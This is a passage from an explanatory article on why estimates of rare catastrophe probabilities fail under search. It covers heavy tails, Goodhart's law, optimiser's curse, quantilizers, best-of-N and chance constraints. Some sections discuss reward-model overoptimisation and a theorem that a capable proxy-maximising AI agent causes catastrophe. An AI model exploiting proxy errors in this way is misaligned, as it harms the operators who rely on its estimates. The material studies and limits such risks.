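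In their simulations of sums of ten losses with a true probability of about 10^−5, a thousand observations gave roughly correct estimates in the light-tailed cases. With 100,000 observations, the light-tailed estimates were mostly within 50% of the truth, but the power-law estimates were still far too low. The power-law cases needed a million observations to do about as well as the light-tailed ones did with a thousand. For sums of a hundred losses and a true probability of about 10^−7, more than three quarters of the estimates in the heaviest-tailed cases were close to zero even with 100 million observations.

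Analysts can therefore sometimes estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe from data that do not contain one. If a blackout requires many power stations to fall slightly short on the same day, and their shortfalls are independent and light-tailed, ordinary days contain most of the information an analyst needs, but they contain very little if one huge shock can cause the blackout.

The usual error bars do not reveal this problem. Huang and colleagues tried the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by drawing new samples from the recorded data. They found that it greatly understated the uncertainty under heavy tails, because a new sample cannot contain a loss larger than the largest one recorded. Adding a fitted tail from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations, helped somewhat but introduced bias. They conclude that having far more than 1/p observations is the most dependable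 approach, and they recommend at least estimating the tail index to find out whether a problem is of the dangerous kind.

### Errors in the size of the loss

An operator can correctly estimate how often catastrophes happen and still misjudge how bad they are. Expected loss, CVaR and exponential utility all depend on that severity.

Sometimes the data contain too few large losses to work with. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) describes an insurer that wants to price a contract covering losses between 50 million and 200 million Danish kroner. Only seven losses in its data are above 50 million, so the price depends on those seven and on the shape the insurer assumes for the tail.

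A long record can mislead too. For a power law with exponent 1.15, the true mean is 7.7 times the smallest possible loss, and only about 10% of losses exceed it. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) uses this example to show how hard it is to estimate the mean of a skewed distribution from data. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) calls the sample mean biased in such cases. It is unbiased whenever the true mean is finite, but most samples contain too few extreme losses and underestimate the true mean, while a few contain a huge loss and greatly overestimate it.

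Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to correct for this in a data set of 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The tail was so heavy that the mean number of deaths seemed to be infinite, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. They therefore transformed the data to remove this upper bound, fitted a power-law tail, and converted the result back to the original scale. The resulting mean, which they call the shadow mean, was at least 1.5 times the sample mean. They report that the conclusion would hold without a third of the data. It still depends on the fitted tail holding for wars larger than any on record.

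Nuclear accidents show how much one event can change an average. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents since 1946 and expressed the damage from each in dollars, counting each death as six million dollars. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the total, so an analyst in 2010 would have calculated an average damage per accident less than half as large as the average with Fukushima included.

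In the same data, milder accidents can also give a false impression of progress. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median damage became about 3.5 times smaller, but the tail became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite mean, so the average does not stabilise as the record grows. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety systems may suppress small accidents but lead to occasional very large ones, though they leave this as a question. Fuller reporting of small accidents may also explain part of the fall in the median.

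### The chance that the analysis is wrong

So far the analyst has had the wrong number in a model of roughly the right kind. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the chance that the whole analysis is unsound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report can give only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance that the argument has a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

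Ord and colleagues judge how common serious flaws are by starting from an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. They add that many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a model error when they left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

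The main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. It did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year, so in this case the flaw had not led to an underestimate of the risk.

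The weak point of the argument is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed. A flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger, so this probability could be very low. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest quantity to estimate, but argue that anyone who uses a very low value should have to justify it. They also reject the objection that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it, because almost any other value is higher when the reported probability is already close to zero. The correction would hardly matter for a reported risk of 10%.

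Reporting a smaller probability does not solve the problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but nobody can be that confident in an argument. Independent arguments are more useful, because the safety case fails only if all of them do. Ord and colleagues credit a 2008 study of the same collider for making three arguments. The first is that any black holes would evaporate. The second is that black holes that did not evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge, which they would have to do for the collider to be dangerous when natural cosmic rays are not. The third is that if stable black holes could shed their charge and consume the Earth quickly, white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have survived as long as they have.

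Suppose an operator relies on a simulator that gives a policy a catastrophe probability of 10^−6, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something important, in which case the true probability is 0.001. The overall probability is then about 1.1 × 10^−5, eleven times the simulator's figure. Finding a policy with a simulated probability of 10^−9 would lower the overall probability only to about 10^−5. It could even raise it, because a search for low simulated risk favours policies whose dangers the simulator leaves out.

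## How the error grows as the search gets stronger

The bias in the lowest estimate grows with the number of policies compared, at a rate that depends largely on the tail of the error distribution. In the two cases worked out below, increasing the number of policies from a thousand to a million makes the lowest estimate about five times more misleading in one case and more than a hundred times in the other.

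### The bias as a function of K

Suppose all K policies have the same true catastrophe probability p, and each estimate is off by a random factor:

p̂_i = p × exp(σZ_i)

The Z_i are independent standard normal variables, so σ is the standard deviation of the error in log-probability. With σ = 1, about 95% of estimates are within a factor of seven of the truth.

The policy with the lowest Z has the lowest estimate. Because normal errors are symmetric, that Z averages −m, where m is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. For this policy, log(p/p̂) therefore averages σm, so the estimated risk is typically too low by a factor of exp(σm).

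| K | m | Factor, normal errors, σ = 1 | Factor, normal errors, σ = 2 | Factor, exponential tails, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.7 | 22 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12 | 150 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 26 | 650 | 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 130 | 17,000 | 16,000 |

This happens even though a single estimate with σ = 1 is on average 1.65 times too high. The average is too high because overestimating by a given factor raises it more than underestimating by the same factor lowers it.

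If the errors are normal, m grows roughly as √(2 log K), so the factor grows more slowly than any power of K. Better data can offset this growth. To keep the factor at 4.7 as K rises from ten to a million, the operator must cut σ to about a third, which takes about ten times as much data if σ is all sampling error.

In the last column, the errors in log-probability have the same standard deviation as in the σ = 1 column, but their tails fall off exponentially. The ratio p/p̂ then follows a power law for large values, and the factor grows roughly as K^0.7. The two columns are almost the same at K = 10, so the error in a small search is a poor guide to the error in a large one. If the errors in log-probability have still heavier tails, and themselves follow a power law with exponent 3, the expected largest error grows as the cube root of K. A thousandfold increase in K then multiplies the logarithm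 of the factor by about ten, and the lowest estimate soon becomes practically zero.

Equal true risks are the worst case, as they were for Smith and Winkler's options. Suppose instead that the true log-probabilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. With K = 1,000, the lowest estimate is typically about 98 times lower than an average policy's. Half of this difference is real on the log scale, so the chosen policy is about ten times safer than average, and its estimate understates its risk by another factor of ten. With K = 1,000,000, both factors are about 31, so the stronger search finds a safer policy but also understates its risk by more.

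### When further search is useful, useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a more general form of this problem. They write M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal, M is the measure being optimised, and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M. To apply this to risk, we can let G be −log p, so that a higher value means a safer policy. This translation is an inference, because nobody in this part of the literature proves anything about catastrophe probabilities. The log scale matters because, on the ordinary scale, an estimate can never be too low by more than p itself, so there is no long tail of optimistic errors.

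Suppose half of a large pool of policies have p = 0.01 and the other half have p = 0.001. We measure errors in powers of ten, so an optimistic error of 2 makes an estimate a hundred times too low. The operator keeps only policies whose estimated probability is below a threshold, and a lower threshold represents a stronger search. The table shows the share of kept policies that are from the safer half.

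| Estimated probability at most | Normal errors | Exponential tails | Power-law tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 10^−6 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10^−8 | 99.7% | 73% | 63% |

(The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. For the other two columns, the probability of an optimistic error above x is ½e^(−x) and ½x^(−3).)

To reach an estimate of 10^−8, a safer policy needs an optimistic error of 5 and a more dangerous one needs an error of 6. With normal errors, the smaller error is about 290 times as likely, so nearly all the policies that get through are from the safer half. With exponential tails, it is e times as likely however tight the threshold. With power-law tails, it is only 1.7 times as likely, and this ratio keeps falling towards 1 as the threshold drops. With such tails, a very strong search is hardly better than choosing at random, and worse than a weaker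 search.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results. When the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the top options falls to zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the expected goal reaches a plateau, which they call weak Goodhart. If the errors instead follow a power law, the correlation among the top options becomes negative, which they call strong Goodhart. The expected goal then rises at first but falls back to its average over all options.

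They also estimate when the damage begins. If ρ is the correlation between M and G over all options, selecting a smaller share than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even with ρ = 0.99 this is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995. This is a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors and does not always hold. If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, M remains an excellent guide. In one of their examples where the error's tail is heavier, the correlation turns negative only when about one in four million options is selected. For risk, this suggests that searching remains useful if true risks vary between policies by more orders of magnitude than the likely error in the estimates.

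A more general theorem comes from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write V for the true value and X for the error, and they assume that

- X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors is large about twice as often as a single one, because one huge error is usually responsible;
- the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X, so that t^p P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

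Their Theorem 5 states that, under these conditions, the expected value of V given X + V ≥ t approaches the ordinary mean of V as t grows. The proof considers different ranges of V separately. For ordinary values v, P(X > t − v) hardly depends on v when t is large, so a high total gives almost no information about V. A high total could also come from an extremely high V, or from a moderately high V and a moderately high X, but both are much rarer than a single huge error.

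"Catastrophic" here means that strong optimisation does no better than no optimisation. If this result is applied to risk, which is again an inference, policies with extremely low estimated probabilities of disaster would on average have the same true log-probability as policies picked at random. The companion result, Theorem 6, covers independent errors whose tails fall faster than any exponential. For such errors, if V has a finite mean and no upper bound, its expected value grows without limit as t grows.

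### Errors that depend on the true risk

These theorems mostly assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. That is doubtful for risk, because whatever makes a policy dangerous may also be what the simulator leaves out. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. If G and ξ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, they find that for large m

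E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They assume that the goal varies more than the error (a > b), which makes the fraction always positive. The goal keeps rising even as its correlation with M falls to zero, and they call this benign Goodhart.

The same fraction can be negative if the error varies more than the goal, even when the tails are light. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25. The negative c means that the more dangerous a policy is, the more its estimate tends to understate the danger. If we again measure in powers of ten, policies whose estimates are 10,000 times lower than average are about ten times more dangerous than average.

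Light tails can also make the problem worse. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale and colleagues, 2019) concerns a program that picks the strategy with the highest apparent return. As the set of strategies grows, the chance that it picks an unethical one tends to 1 unless the returns are fat-tailed. The calculation behind the earlier results can explain this one too, although they seem to conflict. When tails are light, even a small systematic advantage determines which options reach the extremes. In the table above, the safer policies had this advantage. If the simulator instead gave dangerous policies an advantage of the same size, 99.7% of the policies below 10^−8 would be dangerous.

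For heavy-tailed errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi give one worked example but no general theorem. In the example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and optimising M drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so how the error depends on the goal can matter more than how heavy its tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case where the expected goal falls without limit. In their case, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. Checking that the estimates are unbiased and equally noisy for safe and dangerous policies would not detect this difference in the tails.

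Kwa and colleagues show how an unbiased, light-tailed error can also make strong search useless. In their example, V is standard normal. The error is normal when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Options with an extreme total almost always have an ordinary V and a large error, so the search never finds the options with very high V. (They give the limit of V as 0. It is actually 1, because the search still favours the top of the noisy range, but the argument is unaffected.)

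El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The measure underestimated how much the user's preferences would drift towards whatever they had already seen. Across all the algorithms tested, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 candidates, the best one scored 56,539 on the goal, but the one with the highest measure scored 986. They describe this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about practice.

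An operator can learn something about the tails of the error distribution from the estimates. Kwa and colleagues found that one reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers. They take light-tailed scores as a strong indication that the errors are light-tailed too. An operator could plot estimated log-probabilities in the same way, but the plot would not show whether the errors depend on the true risk. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why earlier experiments with reward models found that too much optimisation made results worse.

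Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation turns harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need to limit optimisation. They also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default, because they judge that real errors are unlikely to meet the conditions for a better outcome. They have not measured how often real errors meet those conditions.

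### Limiting how far the search can go

An operator can limit the search without knowing anything about the errors. This requires a reference distribution whose catastrophe probability p₀ is already low, such as the actions experienced human operators take.

In best-of-N selection, the operator draws N candidates from the reference distribution and picks the one with the highest score. The choice can be catastrophic only if at least one of the N candidates is, and the probability of that is at most Np₀. This bound holds however wrong the scores are, even if they are heavy-tailed or their errors depend on the true risk. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it is under the reference distribution.

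The bound is nearly exact in the worst case. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) constructs an example with two possible outputs. The unsafe one is generated with a small probability p₀, but a learned safety check passes it and a learned reward function ranks it first. Best-of-N therefore picks it whenever it appears among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p₀)^N. With p₀ = 10^−6, this is about 0.1% for a thousand candidates, 63% for a million and 95% for three million.

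Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different rule, the quantilizer. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top share q of the reference distribution. Even if every catastrophic action is in that top share,

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophic and in the top share)/q ≤ p₀/q

With p₀ = 10^−6 and q = 0.01, the bound is 10^−4. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, states the result for costs in general. The expected cost is at most ten times that of the reference distribution when choosing from the top 10%, and at most a hundred times when choosing from the top 1%. The announcement also says that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit costs in this way. For instance, if scores are normally distributed, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean,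 while best-of-100 averages 2.51 with the same bound on risk.

An operator who wants a true probability of at most ε can raise N as far as ε/p₀ or lower q as far as p₀/ε. The reward lost by stopping there depends on how rewards are distributed. In the next table, the operator knows the rewards exactly and p₀ = 10^−6.

| Share q | Bound on catastrophe probability | Average reward, normal (standard deviations above the reference mean) | Average reward, power law with exponent 2 (multiples of the reference mean) |
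|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10^−5 | 1.75 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 10^−4 | 2.67 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10^−3 | 3.37 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 10^−2 | 3.96 | 100 |

When rewards are normally distributed, stopping at q = 0.01 instead of 0.0001 cuts the bound on risk a hundredfold and gives up only 1.3 standard deviations of reward. When rewards follow a power law, the same choice gives up nine tenths of the reward. An operator in a field where a few exceptional actions produce most of the value therefore faces much more pressure to loosen the limit.

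*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from a limited search. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless specifying the proxy took an astronomical amount of information. Yet however little information is available, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. This result does not show how to find that proxy or how tight the constraint must be.

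### Why an average measure of distance is not enough

Developers of language models often use another measure to limit the distance from the reference behaviour, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, under the new behaviour, of the log of the ratio of its probabilities to the reference's. Best-of-N has a small KL divergence. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for N = 100.

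A limit on KL divergence does not give the same protection against rare events as best-of-n sampling. Raising the probability of an event from p₀ to a much larger value α requires a KL divergence of only about α log(α/p₀). With p₀ = 10^−6, a policy with a KL divergence of 3.6 can have a 31% chance of catastrophe, whereas the chance under best-of-100 can never exceed 0.01%.

Kwa and colleagues use the same weakness to prove that, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They construct a policy whose reward exceeds a high level t with probability c/t. This raises the average by about c, while the divergence approaches zero as t grows. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N avoids the severe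 form of this problem when rewards have Weibull-type tails, because its average reward can then grow only as a power of log N.

### The dependence on a safe reference

Both bounds are multiples of p₀, so they are only as accurate as the operator's estimate of p₀. If human operators have made 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003 on p₀, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has a bound of 0.3. Showing that p₀ is at most 10^−6 would take about three million decisions without a catastrophe. However, the operator has to estimate only one probability and can fix the reference distribution before collecting the data, so the search does not bias that estimate.

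The post *when to use quantilization* defends using human behaviour as the reference because people writing a reward function may forget some failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is more convincing for everyday mistakes than for rare disasters, which a person could risk for years without noticing. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. If the reference behaviour is acceptable only because its large benefits outweigh its large harms, a quantilizer may multiply the harms without preserving the benefits.

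MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a catastrophe requires three particular actions in a row, each with probability 0.01 under the reference distribution, so the reference risk is 10^−6. A quantilizer that chooses the whole three-step plan with q = 0.01 keeps the risk to at most 10^−4. If the estimates rank those actions highest, a quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 separately at each step raises the probability of each action from 0.01 to 1, making the catastrophe certain.

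## How a limit on estimated probability fails

Best-of-N selection and quantilizers limit risk without estimating how dangerous each option is, but a chance constraint depends entirely on those estimates. The operator can check only whether a policy's estimated probability of catastrophe, p̂_i, is at most ε. Because the estimates contain errors, the set of policies that appear permitted excludes some safe ones, losing their reward, and includes some dangerous ones.

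The operator picks the policy with the highest reward among those that appear to meet the limit. People usually impose a limit because riskier policies have higher rewards, so the limit binds, meaning that the operator would take more risk if allowed. If reward rises steadily with risk, a wrongly admitted policy has a higher reward than every policy that truly meets the limit, so admitting even one is enough to break the limit. If reward were unrelated to risk, a wrongly admitted policy would be no more likely to be chosen than any other.

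### Frequent violations without bias

Suppose ten policies have catastrophe probabilities of 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 0.020, with rewards of 1 to 10 in the same order. If the limit ε is 0.01, the right choice is the fifth policy. The operator runs each policy 1,000 times and permits those with at most ten catastrophes. The five unsafe policies pass with probabilities of about 35%, 17%, 8%, 3% and 1%, so there is a 52% chance that at least one passes. If one does, the operator chooses an unsafe policy, because they all have higher rewards than the safe ones. With ten policies at each level of risk instead of one, the chance rises to 99.9%, and the chosen policy's true catastrophe probability averages about 0.016.

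Every estimate in this example is unbiased, and the operator never looks for a low one. But the noise gives each dangerous policy a chance to pass, and the operator, searching for reward, then picks the most dangerous policy that passed.

Luedtke and Ahmed (2008), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, studied the effect of replacing the true probability of failure with its frequency in N random samples. They minimise cost instead of maximising reward. Suppose the lowest-cost solution that meets the true limit has a risk exactly at that limit, ε. If Nε is at least about ten, this solution also meets the sampled limit about half the time. Whenever it does, the analyst's solution, which has the lowest cost in the sampled problem, costs no more than it does. Any solution that costs less must break the true limit, because no solution that meets the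 limit has a lower cost. Apart from ties, then, the analyst's solution breaks the true limit at least about half the time. More samples make the typical violation smaller but do not bring this share below a half.

Their experiments include a transport problem with 40 suppliers and 50 customers, where shipments must have at least a 95% chance of meeting all the customers' random demands. When they set the limit on failures in the sample at or near the true limit of 5%, they found no solutions that met the true limit, even with large samples. This can happen more than half the time, partly because the solver chooses which sampled demands to leave unmet. It drops those that are expensive to meet in that sample, but a new sample will contain other expensive demands.

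The results were better for a covering problem, in which the solver picks the cheapest set of items that meets random requirements. With both limits at 0.05, two of ten solutions truly met the limit with 1,000 samples, and eight did with 3,000. The solver chooses from a finite list of combinations here, and the best one had a true risk of 0.041, which is 0.009 below the limit. Luedtke and Ahmed prove that with finitely many options, the chance of finding the true best one approaches 1 as the sample grows. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/κ², where κ is the distance from the limit to either the best solution's risk or the lowest risk among the forbidden solutions, whichever is smaller. When there are many options, κ is usually tiny, so many samples are needed.

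The violations in these experiments were frequent but mostly small. With 1,000 samples, the covering solutions had an average risk of 0.056, against a limit of 0.05. But at that limit, 1,000 samples contain about 50 failures. When an operator expects only one or two catastrophes in the data, the same mechanism can admit a policy with ten times the permitted risk.

### Small errors near the limit

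Policies A, B and C in the earlier table had rewards of 10, 12 and 30 and catastrophe probabilities of 0.005, 0.009 and 0.012. With the true probabilities and a limit of 0.01, the operator chooses B. If the operator instead estimates each probability from 1,000 runs, C has about a 35% chance of passing, since an underestimate of 0.002 is enough. The operator then chooses C, because its reward is 30 rather than 12. B has about a 29% chance of failing, and if C fails too, the operator falls back on A.

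Since the limit treats all policies below it alike, the operator also has no reason to leave a margin. This matters when the same error affects every policy's estimate. Suppose the simulator leaves out ice storms and therefore estimates every policy's risk at half its true value. An operator who searches for reward will end up with a policy whose simulated risk is close to 0.01 and whose true risk is close to 0.02. A policy with a simulated risk of 0.004 would have a true risk of 0.008, which still meets the limit, but the operator does not choose it because a riskier policy earns a higher reward.

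### What happens to the price of risk

Solvers that enforce the limit through a price on risk, the Lagrange multiplier λ, adjust it after each round by a rule such as

λ ← max(0, λ + η(p̂ − ε))

where η is the step size. The price therefore falls whenever the estimated risk is below the limit.

Suppose the current policy has a true p of 0.02 but an estimate of 0.008, and ε is 0.01. The solver lowers λ by 0.002η in each round, whereas with a correct estimate it would raise λ by 0.01η. If the simulator omits the relevant danger, the estimate may stay below the limit for every policy the solver tries. In that case, λ falls to zero and the solver maximises reward as if there were no limit.

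If the estimate rises with the true risk, but too slowly, λ settles at a positive value. For example, suppose the limit on estimated risk is 0.01 and the highest reward available at a true risk of p is 1,000√p. With correct estimates, the operator takes p = 0.01 and gets a reward of 100, and λ is 5,000. If every estimate is half the true risk, the operator takes p = 0.02 and gets a reward of 141, and λ is about 7,070. The policy is twice as dangerous, yet λ is higher, because λ measures how much reward the operator would gain from a slightly looser limit on *estimated* risk. A high λ is therefore not evidence that the true limit holds.

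### Large losses within the permitted probability

A limit on probability does not restrict the size of the loss. An optimiser can therefore accept larger losses within the permitted probability ε to earn more elsewhere, even if every probability estimate is exact.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, study an investor who maximises expected utility under a value-at-risk (VaR) limit. The limit applies only to wealth at the end of the period, which may fall below a chosen level with a probability of at most ε. They assume that the investor is risk-averse, knows the true probabilities and can trade continuously in a complete market, where any pattern of payoffs is available at some price.

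Insuring against the worst market outcomes costs the most. The limit lets the investor leave a share ε of outcomes uninsured, so the investor insures against moderate losses and leaves the worst outcomes uninsured. Paying for that insurance reduces the investor's wealth in the uninsured outcomes, so when a large loss occurs, it is larger than it would have been without the limit.

We can calculate the effect for one of Basak and Shapiro's settings, in which an investor with logarithmic utility and a one-year horizon may lose more than 10% of initial wealth with a probability of at most 1%. The interest rate is 5%, and the risky assets have a Sharpe ratio (expected excess return divided by volatility) of 0.4. The limit cuts the chance of losing more than 10% from about 28% to 1%, but in the worst 1% of outcomes it raises the investor's minimum loss from 55% to 60%. In the cases that Basak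 and Shapiro tabulate, the limit makes the worst losses 1% to 10% larger. So the limit greatly reduces moderate losses but somewhat increases the worst ones. It can also encourage gambling before the year ends, because an investor whose wealth is close to the point where protection becomes too expensive holds more stocks than one without a limit, in the hope of recovering.

Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, found a much stronger effect for traders who care little about extreme losses. In their model, neither a VaR limit nor an expected-shortfall (CVaR) limit reduces the highest expected utility that such a trader can reach. The model assumes that the trader's dislike of a loss grows more slowly than some power of the loss with an exponent below 1, such as its square root. This includes anyone with limited liability, whose own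 losses stop at some point however much the firm loses. The model again assumes a complete market with known probabilities and a limit on the final outcome only. It also assumes that the price of protection, relative to the probability of needing it, has no upper bound across outcomes.

Suppose the Sharpe ratio is again 0.4 over one year, with no interest and no starting capital. Insurance against the worst 1% of outcomes then sells for about 2.7 times its expected payout. A trader who sells enough of it to gain 1 unit in 99% of outcomes loses 36 units in the other 1%. VaR at the 1% level doesn't count that loss, so the trader can make the position a thousand times larger without breaching a VaR limit.

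A CVaR limit does restrict this trade. If the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes can't exceed 10, the trader can't lose 36 in all of them. But the trader can still gain 1 almost always by selling insurance against a much rarer disaster, with a probability of about 1 in 100 million and a loss of about 10 million. If the trader's dislike of a loss grows as its square root, this loss hardly affects expected utility. Larger gains require still rarer disasters and larger losses. No real market offers contracts on such events at dependable prices, so the result for CVaR depends more on the idealised market than the result for VaR does.

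The same problem arises outside trading when an operator records every catastrophe as a loss of 100, however large it really is, because the search is then penalised no more for the largest catastrophes than for smaller ones.

Checking the limit repeatedly can help. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, apply the limit at every moment, assuming that the trader keeps the current position for a short period Δ. If the trader can hold only one risky asset and a riskless bond, and returns are normal, the VaR of a position of size π is approximately π(zσ√Δ − mΔ), where σ is the asset's volatility, m is its expected excess return, and z is 2.33 for a 1% limit. The limit therefore caps the position as long as the Sharpe ratio m/σ is below z/√Δ. Over ten trading days, this threshold is about 11.6, far above an ordinary asset's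 Sharpe ratio. They show that a sufficiently strict limit of this kind, on VaR or CVaR, reduces the trader's maximum expected utility. However, they argue that CVaR limits fail again if the trader can use derivatives, because the trader can pass every check by repeatedly replacing one risky option with another.

### A stricter limit as a safety margin

One response to estimation error is to require the estimated risk to be lower than the limit on the true risk. Luedtke and Ahmed tried this on the transport problem. The next table shows how many of ten solutions had a true risk within the limit of 0.05. The first number in each cell is for less variable demand and the second for more variable demand.

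| Sampled limit | 5,000 samples | 7,500 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 6 and 4 | 10 and 9 | 10 and 10 |
| 0.033 | 2 and 1 | 7 and 7 | 10 and 10 |
| 0.036 | 0 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 8 and 4 |

A solution counted as successful only if 250,000 fresh samples showed with 99.9% confidence that it met the limit. With 10,000 samples, lowering the sampled limit from 0.036 to 0.030 raised the average cost of successful solutions by only about 0.2% for the less variable demand and 0.6% for the more variable demand. A sampled limit of 0.036 would also have looked cautious, but it often produced solutions that failed this test.

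They also prove a bound for a finite set of options. If M of them are unsafe and the sampled limit is ε′, then

P(any unsafe option passes) ≤ M × exp(−2N(ε − ε′)²)

The bound covers every unsafe option at once, so it holds however the operator searches among the options that pass. With M = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and ε′ = 0.005, keeping the right-hand side below 5% requires about 198,000 runs per policy. The bound is very conservative when probabilities are small. A Chernoff bound is tighter in such cases and reduces the number to about 6,400.

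Allowing no failures, as in the scenario approach, takes only about 990 runs, but it excludes many good policies. A policy with a true p of 0.004 would pass this test about 2% of the time, compared with about 91% for the test with 6,400 runs and a limit of 0.005. With only 200 runs per policy, lowering the sampled limit from 0.004 to 0.0001 has no effect, since only policies with no catastrophes in those runs pass in either case.

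These guarantees assume that the samples come from the true distribution. A margin can also compensate for model error if the operator knows roughly how large the error is. If the simulator estimates every risk at half its true value, halving the limit corrects the error exactly. But if an agent overestimates how fast a power-law tail decays, the required margin grows as the limit gets stricter. And if the simulator leaves out the only way a policy can fail, the policy's estimated risk is zero, so it passes however strict the limit is.

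### Several limits or a limit on CVaR

An operator who worries about severity could set several limits, for example a probability of at most 0.01 for losses above 100, 0.001 for losses above 1,000 and 0.0001 for losses above 10,000. These limits would stop an optimiser from replacing a permitted loss of 101 with a loss of 1,000,000 at the same probability of 0.01. Tong and colleagues say that their method for rare chance constraints extends easily to several separate limits.

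The problem remains for outcomes beyond the last limit. In the example market, the trader could sell insurance against the worst 0.01% of outcomes, nearly always gaining 1 but otherwise losing about 2,200. All three limits would allow this at any scale. Adding another limit at 0.00001 would push the disaster further into the tail, but checking that limit takes about ten times as much data as checking the previous one. At each limit, an estimate that is slightly too low can also admit a dangerous policy.

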